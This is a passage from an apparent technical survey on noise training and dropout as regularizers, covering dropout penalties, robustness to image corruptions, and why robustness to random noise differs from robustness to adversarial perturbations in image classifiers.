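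In the same paper, Helmbold and Long show that the exact penalty in a deep network can be negative. Their example has two inputs, two hidden ReLUs and an output, and every connection has weight 1. For the input $(1,-1)$, the output without dropout is 0, so with a target of 8 the squared error is 64. Dropout with $\delta=0.5$ on the inputs and hidden units gives an output of 8 with probability 1/16, 4 with probability 2/16 and 0 otherwise. The expected squared error is 54, so the penalty is $-10$.

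The split into smoothed error and variance explains the number. When dropout removes the negative input, the hidden units become active. This raises the average output from 0 to 1, nearer the target, and adds a variance of 5, so the expected squared error is $7^2+5=54$. With a target of 0 it would be $1+5=6$, and the penalty would be positive. The dependence on labels is a basic difference between dropout and weight decay, as Helmbold and Long say, but it does not distinguish dropout from Gaussian noise training, whose curvature term also depends on the labels and can also make the total penalty negative.

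Their finding that the penalty can grow exponentially with depth needs a similar qualification. They consider a network with $K$ inputs, all equal to 1, $d$ layers, $n$ units in each hidden layer and equal positive weights. For a clean output $y$ that matches the target, dropout with $\delta=0.5$ adds

$$y^2\Big[\big(1+\tfrac1K\big)\big(1+\tfrac1n\big)^{d-1}-1\Big]$$

to the squared error. The growth comes mainly from $y$, which can increase exponentially with depth even if no weight exceeds 1. For a fixed output, the penalty changes slowly. With $K=10$ and $n=100$, it goes from $0.11y^2$ with two layers to $0.20y^2$ with ten.

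A third result concerns co-adaptation, in which hidden units come to rely on one another. Hinton's group had suggested that dropout prevents it. Helmbold and Long use a training set of two examples: an input of all zeros with target 0, and an input of all ones with target 1. Positive weights can fit both examples, but with more than 18 inputs and wide enough hidden layers, every network that minimizes the dropout loss has at least one negative weight. This is because positive weights add variance, since the output then rises and falls with the number of inputs that survive dropout. With negative weights, each hidden unit in a group can be made to respond to its own input only when all the earlier inputs have been dropped, so exactly one unit in the group is active as long as any input survives.

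The effect is weaker in actual training. In 1,000 pairs of small networks, each pair starting from the same weights, the dropout network ended with more negative weights in 584 pairs and fewer in 338.

### The effect of random updates

All of these penalties describe the loss averaged over every possible random draw, but training draws one random pattern for each example at each update. Wei and colleagues separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of this randomness by averaging the loss over $k$ independent patterns before each update. This keeps the expected loss the same but divides the variance that dropout adds to the updates by $k$. They trained recurrent language models on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 text datasets, and the models did worse on held-out text as $k$ increased. Adding zero-mean noise to the updates to replace the lost variance restored the original performance,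 so the randomness itself was helping.

They then tried to replace dropout completely with the slope term above and a simplified form of the update noise. The results below are for Penn Treebank, which has about 0.9 million words and symbols. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better.

| Training method | Best validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Weight decay, tuned | 112.0 |
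| Slope term alone | 84.5 |
| Slope term and update noise | 73.0 |
| Dropout | 73.8 |

Without dropout, the best perplexity was around 120, so the slope term accounts for roughly three quarters of dropout's improvement and the update noise for the rest. The slope term also did better than dropout averaged over 32 patterns. Wei and colleagues take this as confirmation that the term matches dropout's explicit effect, but two equivalent objectives should perform equally well. The difference suggests that the slope term is a somewhat better regularizer than the average loss it approximates.

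Without the weighting by predicted probabilities, the Jacobian penalty is a poor substitute for dropout in this task. When the researchers replaced $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ with the identity matrix, which penalizes the sensitivity of all logits equally, the best perplexity was 108.8, hardly better than weight decay.

The benefit of random updates disappeared with more data. On WikiText-103, which has about 103 million words and symbols, a transformer reached a perplexity of 29.5 without regularization, 24.1 with the slope term alone, 23.4 with ordinary dropout and 23.1 with dropout averaged over four patterns. The slope term needs second-order calculations, which made training about three times slower than with dropout in the Penn Treebank experiments.

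Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, study the updates mathematically. A two-layer "student" network learns from labels made by adding random errors to the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. Every update uses a new example, so the student cannot memorize a training set, but each label's error still affects the weights. Without dropout, all the student's hidden units learn from the same examples and pick up similar errors, which add up in the output. With dropout, the units often train separately, so their errors partly cancel. The whole network can then predict better, even though each unit matches the teacher less closely.

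The best drop probability rises with the amount of label noise and also depends on the learning rate. For a student with two hidden units and a teacher with one, at a learning rate of 0.5, dropout helps early in training only if the variance of the label noise exceeds about 0.24. At a learning rate of 1, it helps even with clean labels. If the learning rate is also tuned, the best choice early in training is no dropout. This suggests that dropout in this setting partly compensates for updates that are too large.

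Too much dropout can hinder learning later in training. Normally, the student's hidden units first learn the same mixture of the teacher's units, and then each specializes in one of them. Mori and Mignacco show that, when the two networks have equal width and the learning rate is small, specialization never begins if the drop probability is above a critical value. With very noisy labels, an unspecialized student can still have lower error than a specialized one. With moderate noise, heavier dropout is better for short training and lighter dropout for long training.

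### A deterministic replacement in transformers

Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2026), in *Explicit Dropout*, propose to replace random dropout in transformers with a fixed penalty. A transformer layer computes three linear functions of its inputs, called queries, keys and values, and then applies a small feed-forward network. The researchers derive a separate penalty for each part, with its own adjustable strength. They tested it on images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), on finding actions in videos (THUMOS14, with two sets of video features) and on music genres (GTZAN). The scores are accuracy in percent, or mean average precision for THUMOS14:

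| Task | Best random dropout | Best fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| THUMOS14, Kinetics features | 64.6 | 64.7 |
| THUMOS14, ActivityNet features | 55.9 | 56.5 |
| GTZAN | 85.0 | 85.8 |

The gains are small, and the loss on CIFAR-100 is larger than any of them. The comparison also favored the fixed penalty, since its column shows the best of five variants and the other column shows the best of three. The experiments included no network trained without regularization, so it is unclear how much either method helped.

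A more serious problem is that Agrawal and colleagues use the factor $\delta^2$ for the squared terms, where it should be $\delta$. Without rescaling, dropout removes coordinate $j$ with probability $\delta$. The average product of the amounts removed from two different coordinates is $\delta^2x_jx_k$, but the average square of the amount removed from a single coordinate is $\delta x_j^2$. Because the derivation uses $\delta^2$ for both, its penalty measures the effect of shrinking the whole input by the fraction $\delta$ and omits the variance $\delta(1-\delta)x_j^2$, which is the source of every dropout penalty in this section. For a linear layer, the resulting penalty is $\tfrac12\delta^2$ times the squared size of the layer's output.

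The experiments thus show that a penalty on the size of layer outputs can compete with random dropout on some tasks, but they do not test the dropout penalty itself. The closest comparison is with an earlier formula by Arora and colleagues, which multiplies each hidden unit's average squared value by its squared outgoing weights. When applied only to the feed-forward layers, that formula reached 86.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 55.4% on CIFAR-100, within about 1.5 points of the new penalty on the same layers.

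## What does noise training improve in practice?

Noise training tends to improve accuracy slightly on new data and more on randomly corrupted data. On image benchmarks, the benefit extends to blur and compression, but less reliably to fog and low contrast. Too much noise lowers accuracy on clean inputs, and the best amount depends on the task. Noise that follows known patterns in the data can work much better than plain Gaussian noise, but it often helps little against other disturbances.

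### Accuracy on new data

Experiments with input noise predate Bishop's analysis. *Staying on the Manifold* cites Sietsma and Dow's *Creating artificial neural networks that generalize* (1991) as early research on how input noise affects generalization. In 1996, An compared noise on the inputs, outputs, weights and weight updates on one regression and one classification problem. Input noise improved performance on new data in both problems. Weight noise helped only in the classification problem, and noise on the outputs or weight updates had practically no effect.

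In 2011, Rifai and colleagues compared noise training with an explicit slope penalty on handwritten digits. They used the MNIST dataset (50,000 training images and 10,000 test images), a version of it with every pixel rounded to black or white, and the smaller USPS dataset. Their networks had tanh hidden units, and noise with $\sigma=0.1$ worked best. The test errors, in percent, were:

| Training method | MNIST | MNIST, black and white | USPS |
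|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 1.82 | 2.01 | 5.74 |
| Weight decay | 1.66 | 2.20 | 5.60 |
| Noise | 1.33 | 1.70 | 4.85 |
| Slope penalty | 1.31 | 1.65 | 4.85 |
| Noise and slope penalty | 1.19 | 1.51 | 4.60 |

On MNIST, training with noise reduced errors from 182 to 133. If the two networks made their errors independently, chance would typically produce a difference of about 18, so the gain is probably real. The researchers do not report how much the results varied between training runs. Weight decay penalizes large weights, which in a nonlinear network is not the same as penalizing large slopes. It helped less than noise and made the black-and-white results worse.

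The numbers of MNIST test errors with noise and with the slope penalty differed by only 2, which fits the theory. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ hardly ever changes which digit an image shows, so the target has almost no curvature around each training image, and the two methods should nearly agree. Tuning the strength of each method separately would also hide any constant factor between them. The two networks may still compute different functions, since networks with similar error rates can misclassify different images.

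The combination made 14, 19 and about 5 fewer errors than noise alone on the three datasets. Each of these differences could be chance, but there is a theoretical reason to expect an improvement. The slope penalty at noisy inputs that Rifai and colleagues analyzed expands to

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\rVert^2\approx\lambda\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2+\lambda\sigma^2\big(\lVert H\rVert^2+\nabla f\cdot\nabla(\Delta f)\big).$$

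The term in $\lVert H\rVert^2$ discourages the spikes discussed earlier. In ordinary noise training its coefficient is $\sigma^4/2$, for a squared error without the factor ½. Rifai and colleagues give the combined method's coefficient as $2\lambda\sigma^2$, but the correct value is $\lambda\sigma^2$, so their figure exaggerates the contrast with noise training. If $\lambda=\sigma^2$, so that the penalty is as strong as the slope term of noise training, the combined method penalizes squared curvature only twice as much as noise training does. Its advantage is that $\lambda$ can be larger than $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the coefficient is 20 times that of noise training.

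The network trained with both methods was also the most robust to Gaussian noise added to the test images. ReLU networks seemed to gain less from noise training than from the slope penalty alone.

### Randomly corrupted images

Training on noisy images predictably helps a network classify noisy images, but researchers have disagreed about whether it also helps with other corruptions. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that it does if the noise level is right. They took ResNet50, a standard image classifier already trained on ImageNet photographs, and continued training it with Gaussian noise added to half the images in each batch. They then tested it on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five severities.

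The best noise level was about $\sigma=0.5$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. This is far too large for the small-noise formula to apply. The training program also clips each pixel to the valid range, which raises a black pixel to 0.20 on average, so the noise no longer has mean zero.

| Corruption | Accuracy before noise training (%) | Accuracy after noise training (%) |
|---|---|---|
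| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 38 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 |
| Low contrast | 39 | 39 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 |

Average accuracy on the corruptions other than noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. The network also tolerated more Gaussian noise before misclassifying an image. The median length of the noise vector rose from 39.0 to 74.8, or from about 0.10 to 0.19 per coordinate for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels.

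In the linear case, noise reduces the weights most on inputs that vary little, which suggests why the benefit is uneven. In photographs, fine detail varies much less than broad areas of light and dark. A noise-trained classifier should therefore depend less on fine detail, which blur, pixelation and compression destroy, and more on broad patterns of brightness, which fog and low contrast alter.

Earlier studies found weak or no transfer to other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues point out that one of these studies used much stronger noise. Another trained a different network from scratch, with noise of random strength on every image. In Rusak and colleagues' own experiments, choosing $\sigma$ at random from five values between 0.08 and 0.38 gave 45.2% accuracy on the non-noise corruptions, compared with 47.1% for a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5.

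### Losing accuracy on clean data

Despite the strong noise, ResNet50's accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%. Keeping half of each batch clean probably helped. For squared error with unlimited, evenly spread data, the best function for a mixture of clean and noisy inputs is a weighted average of the target and its smoothed version. In the earlier sine-wave problem at $\sigma\omega=1$, noise on every input reduces the height of the wave to 0.61, noise on half of them to 0.80, and noise on a fifth of them to 0.92.

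*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* tests a schedule that alternates between clean and noisy epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The researchers trained a convolutional network for 100 epochs on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. With Gaussian noise, the errors in percent were:

| Noisy epochs | Clean images | All corruptions | Corruptions other than noise |
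|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 52.6 | 47.1 |
| Every tenth | 24.9 | 47.5 | 43.2 |
| Every fifth | 25.0 | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Every other | 28.3 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| All | 43.4 | 50.7 | 51.9 |

Training with occasional noise slightly improved accuracy on clean images, but constant noise sharply reduced it. The network trained with constant noise also did worse on corruptions other than noise than a network trained without noise. The researchers also shrank the weight updates in noisy epochs to 0.4 times the size of those in the preceding clean epochs. Without this step, error over all corruptions fell to 43.1%, but clean error rose to 27.6%. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with small amounts of noise helping networks handle noisy images and larger amounts reducing accuracy.

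Gaussian noise in this schedule penalizes slope equally in every input direction. The paper describes this as a curvature penalty, but the curvature is that of the loss, which includes the slope term. The researchers also tried impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Its second-order penalty gives a pixel with value $x$ a weight proportional to $\tfrac12-x+x^2$, so black and white pixels count twice as much as mid-gray ones. With impulse noise in every other epoch, clean error was 25.3%, about the same as without noise.

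On ImageNet, interleaved Gaussian noise reduced error more for a vision transformer than for ResNet50. The transformer's clean error fell from 20.1% to 19.5%, and its average error on ImageNet-C fell from 69.5% to 66.1%. On ImageNet-R, a set of altered images that tests performance outside the training distribution, its error fell from 55.9% to 53.8%. For ResNet50, these three errors fell by only 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8 points, and impulse noise worked better than Gaussian noise.

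The transformer improved on every kind of corruption, by about 5 points on the three noise types and by 2.2 to 3.4 points on the others, including fog and low contrast. The ResNet50 results are harder to interpret because the model's error on ImageNet-C without noise training was 89.1%, while Rusak and colleagues measured 60.8% for the same architecture.

One experiment used impulse noise that replaced 65% of the pixels. When training stopped during a noisy phase, the interleaved network did better on noisy test images than a network trained only on noisy images. Training only on noisy images already minimizes the expected loss on such images, so the advantage must come from the limited training data or the course of training rather than from a better training objective. The researchers suggest that switching helps the network escape poor solutions, but they ran each schedule only once.

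Plain noise is also a fairly weak form of data augmentation. AugMix, which blends several image transformations, reduced the CIFAR-100 corruption error to 36.9% by itself. Adding interleaved Gaussian noise lowered it to 35.3%.

### Noise along the data's own surface

Much of the Gaussian noise added to an input moves it in directions in which real inputs never vary. *Staying on the Manifold* considers data that lie on a curved surface, such as the Swiss roll, a sheet rolled into a spiral. Gaussian noise pushes a point off the sheet and toward the next layer of the roll, where the correct output may be quite different.

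Tangent noise removes the part of each noise vector that is perpendicular to the sheet. If $P$ is the matrix that projects a vector onto the tangent plane, the noise covariance is $\sigma^2P$ and the slope term becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert P\,\nabla f\rVert^2.$$

Tangent noise penalizes changes in the output along the sheet but lets the function change sharply between layers. Because the sheet curves, a large tangent step still moves off it. The researchers therefore also tested noise that follows the sheet, either along a shortest path or in a random walk.

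One study trained small networks on six surfaces in three dimensions, mostly with 200 training points each. On the Swiss roll, ordinary Gaussian noise gave the same error as no noise. Tangent noise reduced the error to 62% of that level, shortest-path noise to 47% and random-walk noise to 46%. Shortest-path and random-walk noise, which stay on the surface, were also less sensitive to the choice of $\sigma$. On the other five surfaces, no kind of noise made a clear difference.

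The researchers expect larger gains in high dimensions. If the data lie on a $k$-dimensional surface among $d$ input coordinates, only a fraction $k/d$ of the noise's average squared length lies along the surface. This fraction is two thirds for a sheet in three dimensions, but it could be tiny for images. However, the experiments used surfaces with known formulas, and no such formula is known for photographs. Tangent noise also does not reduce sensitivity to disturbances that move inputs off the surface, such as ordinary sensor noise.

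### Noise taken from real disturbances

Ballyk and colleagues, whose method penalizes sensitivity to eye and heart signals in brain recordings, tested it on 12,000 recordings of one person imagining the digits 0 to 9. For single recordings, it did not help EEGNet, a convolutional network designed for brain signals. Accuracy was 33.2% with the added signals and 33.7% without them. When the researchers averaged ten recordings of the same digit to reduce other noise, the added signals raised accuracy from 73.0% to 76.3%. (The paper's abstract gives a gain of 4.7 points, but its tables show 3.3.)

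Training with plain white noise gave 74.7% accuracy in the same test. The 1.6-point difference between the two kinds of noise is about as large as its standard error, so it is only weak evidence that the shape of the noise matters. With a simpler network, white noise did slightly better, at 57.8% compared with 57.4%. Replacing all the original recordings with altered ones reduced EEGNet's accuracy to 62.6%, so mixing again worked better than constant noise.

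A clearer test of shape comes from Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*. They measured how a corruption such as motion blur changes the values in a hidden layer of a small convolutional network, and computed the covariance of those changes. They then added Gaussian noise with that covariance to the layer and retrained the later layers on clean images of clothing. For comparison, they used unshaped noise with the same total variance. Any difference between the two therefore comes from the directions of the noise. Accuracy on corrupted test images, in percent, was:

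| Corruption | No noise | Unshaped noise | Shaped noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 30 | 29 | 64 |
| Rotation | 28 | 30 | 63 |
| Brightness change | 57 | 44 | 84 |
| Gaussian noise | 59 | 62 | 82 |
| Elastic distortion | 79 | 79 | 77 |

The unshaped noise did not help with motion blur, whereas the input noise used by Rusak and colleagues did. But the unshaped noise was added to a hidden layer, and the layers before it stayed fixed, so they could not learn to respond less to fine detail.

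The best noise strength varied with the corruption, and stronger noise lowered accuracy on clean images. For medium-severity motion blur, increasing the noise variance per hidden unit from 0.5 to 2 reduced accuracy from 70% to 64%.

The large gains in the table required examples of the corruption in advance and mostly did not transfer to other corruptions. When Preble and colleagues shaped the noise to match one corruption and tested the network on another, the network usually did little or no better than one trained without noise. This is expected, because the penalty does little to reduce the network's sensitivity in directions where the noise has little variance. The main exceptions were pairs of similar corruptions. Noise shaped to match Gaussian noise also helped with impulse noise, and noise shaped to match snow helped with changes in brightness.

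## Why can a network withstand random noise and still fail under a chosen perturbation?

When an input has $d$ coordinates, with $d$ in the thousands, a random noise vector is long, but nearly all of its length lies in directions that barely affect the network's output. A chosen perturbation lies entirely in the most sensitive direction, so it can have the same effect while being about $\sqrt d$ times shorter. Noise training penalizes the slope in that direction, but only in proportion to the noise variance $\sigma^2$. With cross-entropy, even this penalty nearly disappears once the input is several $\sigma$ from the decision boundary.

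### The factor of √d

Let $g$ be the gradient of a score, such as the difference between the logits of two classes. To first order, noise changes the score by $g\cdot\varepsilon$, a sum of $d$ random terms that mostly cancel. The sum has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert g\rVert$. The noise vector itself has length about $\sigma\sqrt d$, because its squared length adds up $d$ squares that average $\sigma^2$ each. A perturbation of that same length pointed along $g$ has no cancellation and changes the score by

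$$\sigma\sqrt d\,\lVert g\rVert .$$

The ratio of the two effects is $\sqrt d$, which is 28 for MNIST digits (784 pixels), about 55 for CIFAR-10 images (3,072 coordinates) and about 388 for color ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels.

If the limit applies to each coordinate separately, the ratio of worst-case to random change also depends on the gradient. Let $\eta$ be the largest change allowed per coordinate. The worst perturbation moves every coordinate by $\eta$ in the harmful direction, which changes the score by $\eta\lVert g\rVert_1$, where $\lVert g\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. If each coordinate instead moves by $+\eta$ or $-\eta$ at random, the change has a standard deviation of only $\eta\lVert g\rVert_2$, where $\lVert g\rVert_2$ is the ordinary length. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and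 Gaussian noise* that, for linear classifiers, the gap between random and worst-case robustness follows the ratio $\lVert g\rVert_1/\lVert g\rVert_2$, up to constants. For a gradient in a random direction, the ratio is about $0.8\sqrt d$, or 44 for CIFAR-10. It falls to 1 if the score depends on only one coordinate, because there are then no other random changes to cancel that coordinate's effect.

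This argument doesn't require a deep network. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that the effect of such a change can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, $d$. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out that a unit with more inputs usually starts training with smaller weights, about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, so the effect grows only as $\sqrt d$. They prove this for most common architectures at the start of training. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training, though stronger regularization weakened it.

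### A boundary that noise almost never reaches

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its predicted class changes. Suppose the boundary near some CIFAR-10 image is flat and 0.5 away, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 0.5 pointed straight at the boundary reaches it. If that perturbation changes all 3,072 coordinates by the same magnitude, each changes by 0.009, or about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

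Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$ is about 5.5 long, eleven times the distance to the boundary. But only its component perpendicular to the boundary matters, and this component is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation 0.1. To cross, it has to exceed five standard deviations. Writing $\Phi$ for the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function (called $G$ earlier), the probability is

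$$\Phi(-5)\approx 2.9\times10^{-7},$$

or about 3 in 10 million. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a run of 200 epochs uses 10 million noisy images. If every image were 0.5 from a flat boundary, about three of those 10 million would land on the wrong side.

The distance of 0.5 is realistic. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained a small convolutional network on each pair of CIFAR-10 classes and moved images along the gradient of the loss until the prediction changed. The average distance was between 0.35 and 1.5, depending on the pair.

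For a flat boundary the calculation also runs backward. If noise causes errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, the distance to the boundary must be

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the example of a 1% error rate at $\sigma=0.1$, which puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23. They tested the flat-boundary formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and searched separately for the nearest misclassified point. Most results were close to the formula's prediction, including those for networks trained with noise. On this evidence, adversarial examples are no closer than one should expect from a network's error rate under noise, and explaining them does not require an unusually shaped boundary.

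By the same formula, noise training would have to reduce the error rate at $\sigma=0.1$ to $\Phi(-10)$, which is below $10^{-23}$, to keep a flat boundary 1 unit away. A sample of 10 million noisy images would almost certainly contain no errors at that rate, but the same is true at a rate of $10^{-10}$, which puts the boundary only 0.64 away.

Without flatness, we can't infer the distance from the clean image to the nearest error from a low error rate under noise. Suppose the network is wrong everywhere in a ball of radius 1 whose nearest point is 0.1 from the image. Every point of the ball is within 2.1 of the image, but noise vectors at $\sigma=0.1$ have lengths very close to 5.5, so noisy images essentially never land in the ball. The average loss under noise can therefore be tiny even though the largest loss within 0.2 of the image is large.

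A weaker statement does hold for error regions of any shape. Ford and colleagues derive it from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which gives the minimum probability that a Gaussian random point lands within a given distance of a set, based on the probability of the set itself. If noise causes errors at rate $\mu$, then at least half of the *noisy* images lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. With a 1% error rate at $\sigma=0.1$, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most about 0.23 for any network.

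### The two penalties compared

Noise training penalizes slope too, so it might seem that it should push the boundary away even when no noisy image crosses it. The question is how hard it pushes. The first-order change in the loss averages to zero under noise, which leaves a penalty of order $\sigma^2$. An attacker chooses the sign of the change, so the first-order term stays. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that the worst perturbation of size $r$ raises the loss, to first order, by

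$$r\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert_*,$$

where the star marks the dual norm. This is the ordinary length of the gradient if the attacker has a Euclidean limit, and the sum of absolute values if the limit applies to each coordinate. Training on an equal mixture of clean examples and worst-case examples adds half of this amount to the clean loss. The researchers compare the result with Bishop's, with adversarial noise in place of random noise.

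For squared error and a network with one output that is linear near the training input, the earlier formulas for a linear model apply, with $\nabla f$ in place of $w$. With a Euclidean limit, the penalties are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{noise:}\quad & \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2,\\[4pt]
\text{worst case:}\quad & r\,|f-t|\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert+\tfrac{r^2}{2}\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

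If the error is 0.1, the gradient has length 1 and $r=\sigma=0.01$, the noise penalty is 0.00005 and the worst-case penalty is 0.00105, which is 21 times as large. If the network fits the label exactly, the first-order term is zero and the penalties differ only in that the worst-case one has $r$ in place of $\sigma$.

Both methods penalize the same gradient, so noise training penalizes sensitivity in every direction, but its penalty is too weak. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ penalizes the gradient only as much as protection against perturbations of length 0.1 requires, even though the noise vectors themselves have length 5.5. Protecting a fitted CIFAR-10 example against every perturbation of length 5.5 would require a penalty coefficient 3,072 times as large.

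When an attacker's perturbation is limited in each coordinate, the two penalties also measure different properties of the gradient. Noise training penalizes the gradients $(3,4)$ and $(5,0)$ equally because both have length 5. The attacker's effect depends on the sum of the absolute values, which is 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so a network with the first gradient is more vulnerable. In $d$ dimensions, this sum can differ by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$ between gradients of equal length.

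### Confident predictions

Cross-entropy makes the weakness worse. As shown earlier, its slope term carries the weight $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero for a confident prediction. Take the image 0.5 from a flat boundary, and suppose the logit of the correct class falls linearly from 10 at the image to 0 at the boundary. The logit's gradient then has length 20, and noise with $\sigma=0.1$ changes the logit with a standard deviation of only 2. The losses are:

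| Change to the image | Length | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.00005 |
| Gaussian noise, average | about 5.5 | 0.0003 |
| Chosen | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| Chosen | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Chosen | 1 | 10 |

Training with noise can reduce the average loss by only another 0.0003. Multiplying the network's logits by 5 achieves nearly all of that reduction without moving the boundary. The average loss under noise then falls below one millionth, while the loss under the chosen perturbation of length 1 rises from 10 to 50.

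Goodfellow and colleagues note that in logistic regression, the adversarial training penalty can also fade once predictions are confident enough. However, it fades at a different distance from the boundary. In this example the worst-case logit at radius $r$ is $20(0.5-r)$, which is positive only if the boundary is farther away than $r$. Scaling up the logits does not help if the worst-case logit is negative, so training has to move the boundary beyond $r$ first. Under noise, a boundary a few $\sigma$ away is enough to make the loss negligible, and for an image classifier a few $\sigma$ is a small fraction of the noise vector's length.

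### Several outputs

A classifier with many classes has a Jacobian $J$ instead of one gradient. Its singular values $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$ are the factors by which it stretches a particular set of mutually perpendicular input directions. Noise and the worst perturbation of length $r$ change the outputs by squared amounts of

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert J\varepsilon\rVert^2=\sigma^2\sum_i s_i^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}\lVert J\delta\rVert^2=r^2s_1^2 .$$

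The slope term for squared error is the sum of the squared entries of $J$. This equals the sum of the squared singular values of $J$, but an attacker uses only the largest singular value.

The network less sensitive to random noise can be more sensitive to a chosen perturbation. Suppose one network has a single nonzero singular value of 3 and another has ten singular values of 1. The sums of squares are 9 and 10, so the noise penalty is slightly smaller for the first network, although a chosen perturbation changes its outputs three times as much. A network with ten outputs has at most ten nonzero singular values $s_i$, so $\sum_i s_i^2$ is at most $10s_1^2$, where $s_1$ is the largest. For CIFAR-10, this factor of at most 10 is small compared with the factor of 3,072 in strength.

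*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) connects adversarial training to the largest singular value, $s_1$. The power method, the standard method for computing $s_1$, starts from a random vector, multiplies it by $J$ and then by the transpose of $J$, rescales it and repeats. Each round strengthens the component along the most sensitive direction. The paper proves that an iterative attack is equivalent to the power method, with a forward and a backward pass through the network replacing the two multiplications, if the attack maximizes the change in the logits and the network is linear over the region searched. Noise training uses only the random starting vector. In the paper's experiments, adversarial perturbations lined up with the most sensitive directions, and adversarial training reduced the singular values.

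### Why stronger noise is not a cure

Because the two penalties differ mainly in strength, raising $\sigma$ could close the gap, but the noise would have to be very large. Matching the worst-case penalty at radius $r$ on a fitted example requires $\sigma = r$. For $r=0.5$ on CIFAR-10, the noise on every coordinate would then have a standard deviation of half the brightness range, and the noise vector would have a length of about 28. The largest possible distance between two images, from all black to all white, is about 55.

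Noise lowers accuracy long before that. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of $\sigma=0.15$. Under that noise, it classified 99.9% of its training images correctly but only 77.5% of test images, whereas an ordinary network scored 95% on clean test images. Part of the loss comes from noise hiding the image and part from overfitting, as the gap between training and test accuracy shows.

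The match between $\sigma$ and $r$ also relies on the small-noise formula, but strong noise blurs the target, as in the sine-wave problem. Withstanding the worst perturbation in a small ball doesn't require this blurring if images of different classes are more than twice the ball's radius apart, because a flexible network can then be constant around each image and change sharply in between.

Networks can tolerate more noise on larger images. Rusak and colleagues trained on ImageNet with $\sigma=0.5$ and almost no loss of clean accuracy, though half of each training batch was clean. But a chosen perturbation is also harder to see in a larger image. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over 150,528 coordinates changes each by 0.0026, less than one brightness step.

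Even a strong slope penalty may not keep gradients small on new inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the size of the loss gradients differed greatly between training and test images. They suggest that networks tend to return to the steep gradients they had before training when inputs are away from the training set.

### Random subspaces and curved boundaries

Between pure noise and a free choice of direction lies an attacker who can choose, but only among some directions. Fawzi and colleagues analyze this case. They pick a random subspace with $m$ dimensions and look for the shortest perturbation inside it that changes the prediction. For a linear classifier at distance $D$ from its boundary, they prove that the length is about

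$$\sqrt{\frac dm}\,D .$$

A random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space contains, on average, a fraction $m/d$ of the squared length of the direction perpendicular to the boundary. When $m=d$, the attacker is unrestricted and needs a perturbation only as long as $D$, the distance to the boundary. When $m=1$, the perturbation must follow one random line, and the length needed is of order $\sqrt d\,D$, though it varies widely between lines. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already proved a bound for random noise. Under this bound, a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 tolerates noise at least 17 times as long as the average distance from an input to the boundary, with an error rate of 1%.

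An attacker needs only a little freedom in choosing the perturbation to change the predicted class. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, the perturbation need only be 10 times the worst-case length. In the running example, an attacker confined to 31 random directions out of 3,072 could reach the boundary with a perturbation of length 5, slightly shorter than ordinary noise at $\sigma=0.1$. Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four image classifiers, with $m$ as small as $d/100$, and the average lengths they measured were within 10% of it. They also restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, and an imperceptible pattern of these words still changed the predicted class.

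For a nonlinear classifier, the theorem needs the boundary to be nearly flat. Let $R$ be the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on either side, at its most sharply curved point. The condition is

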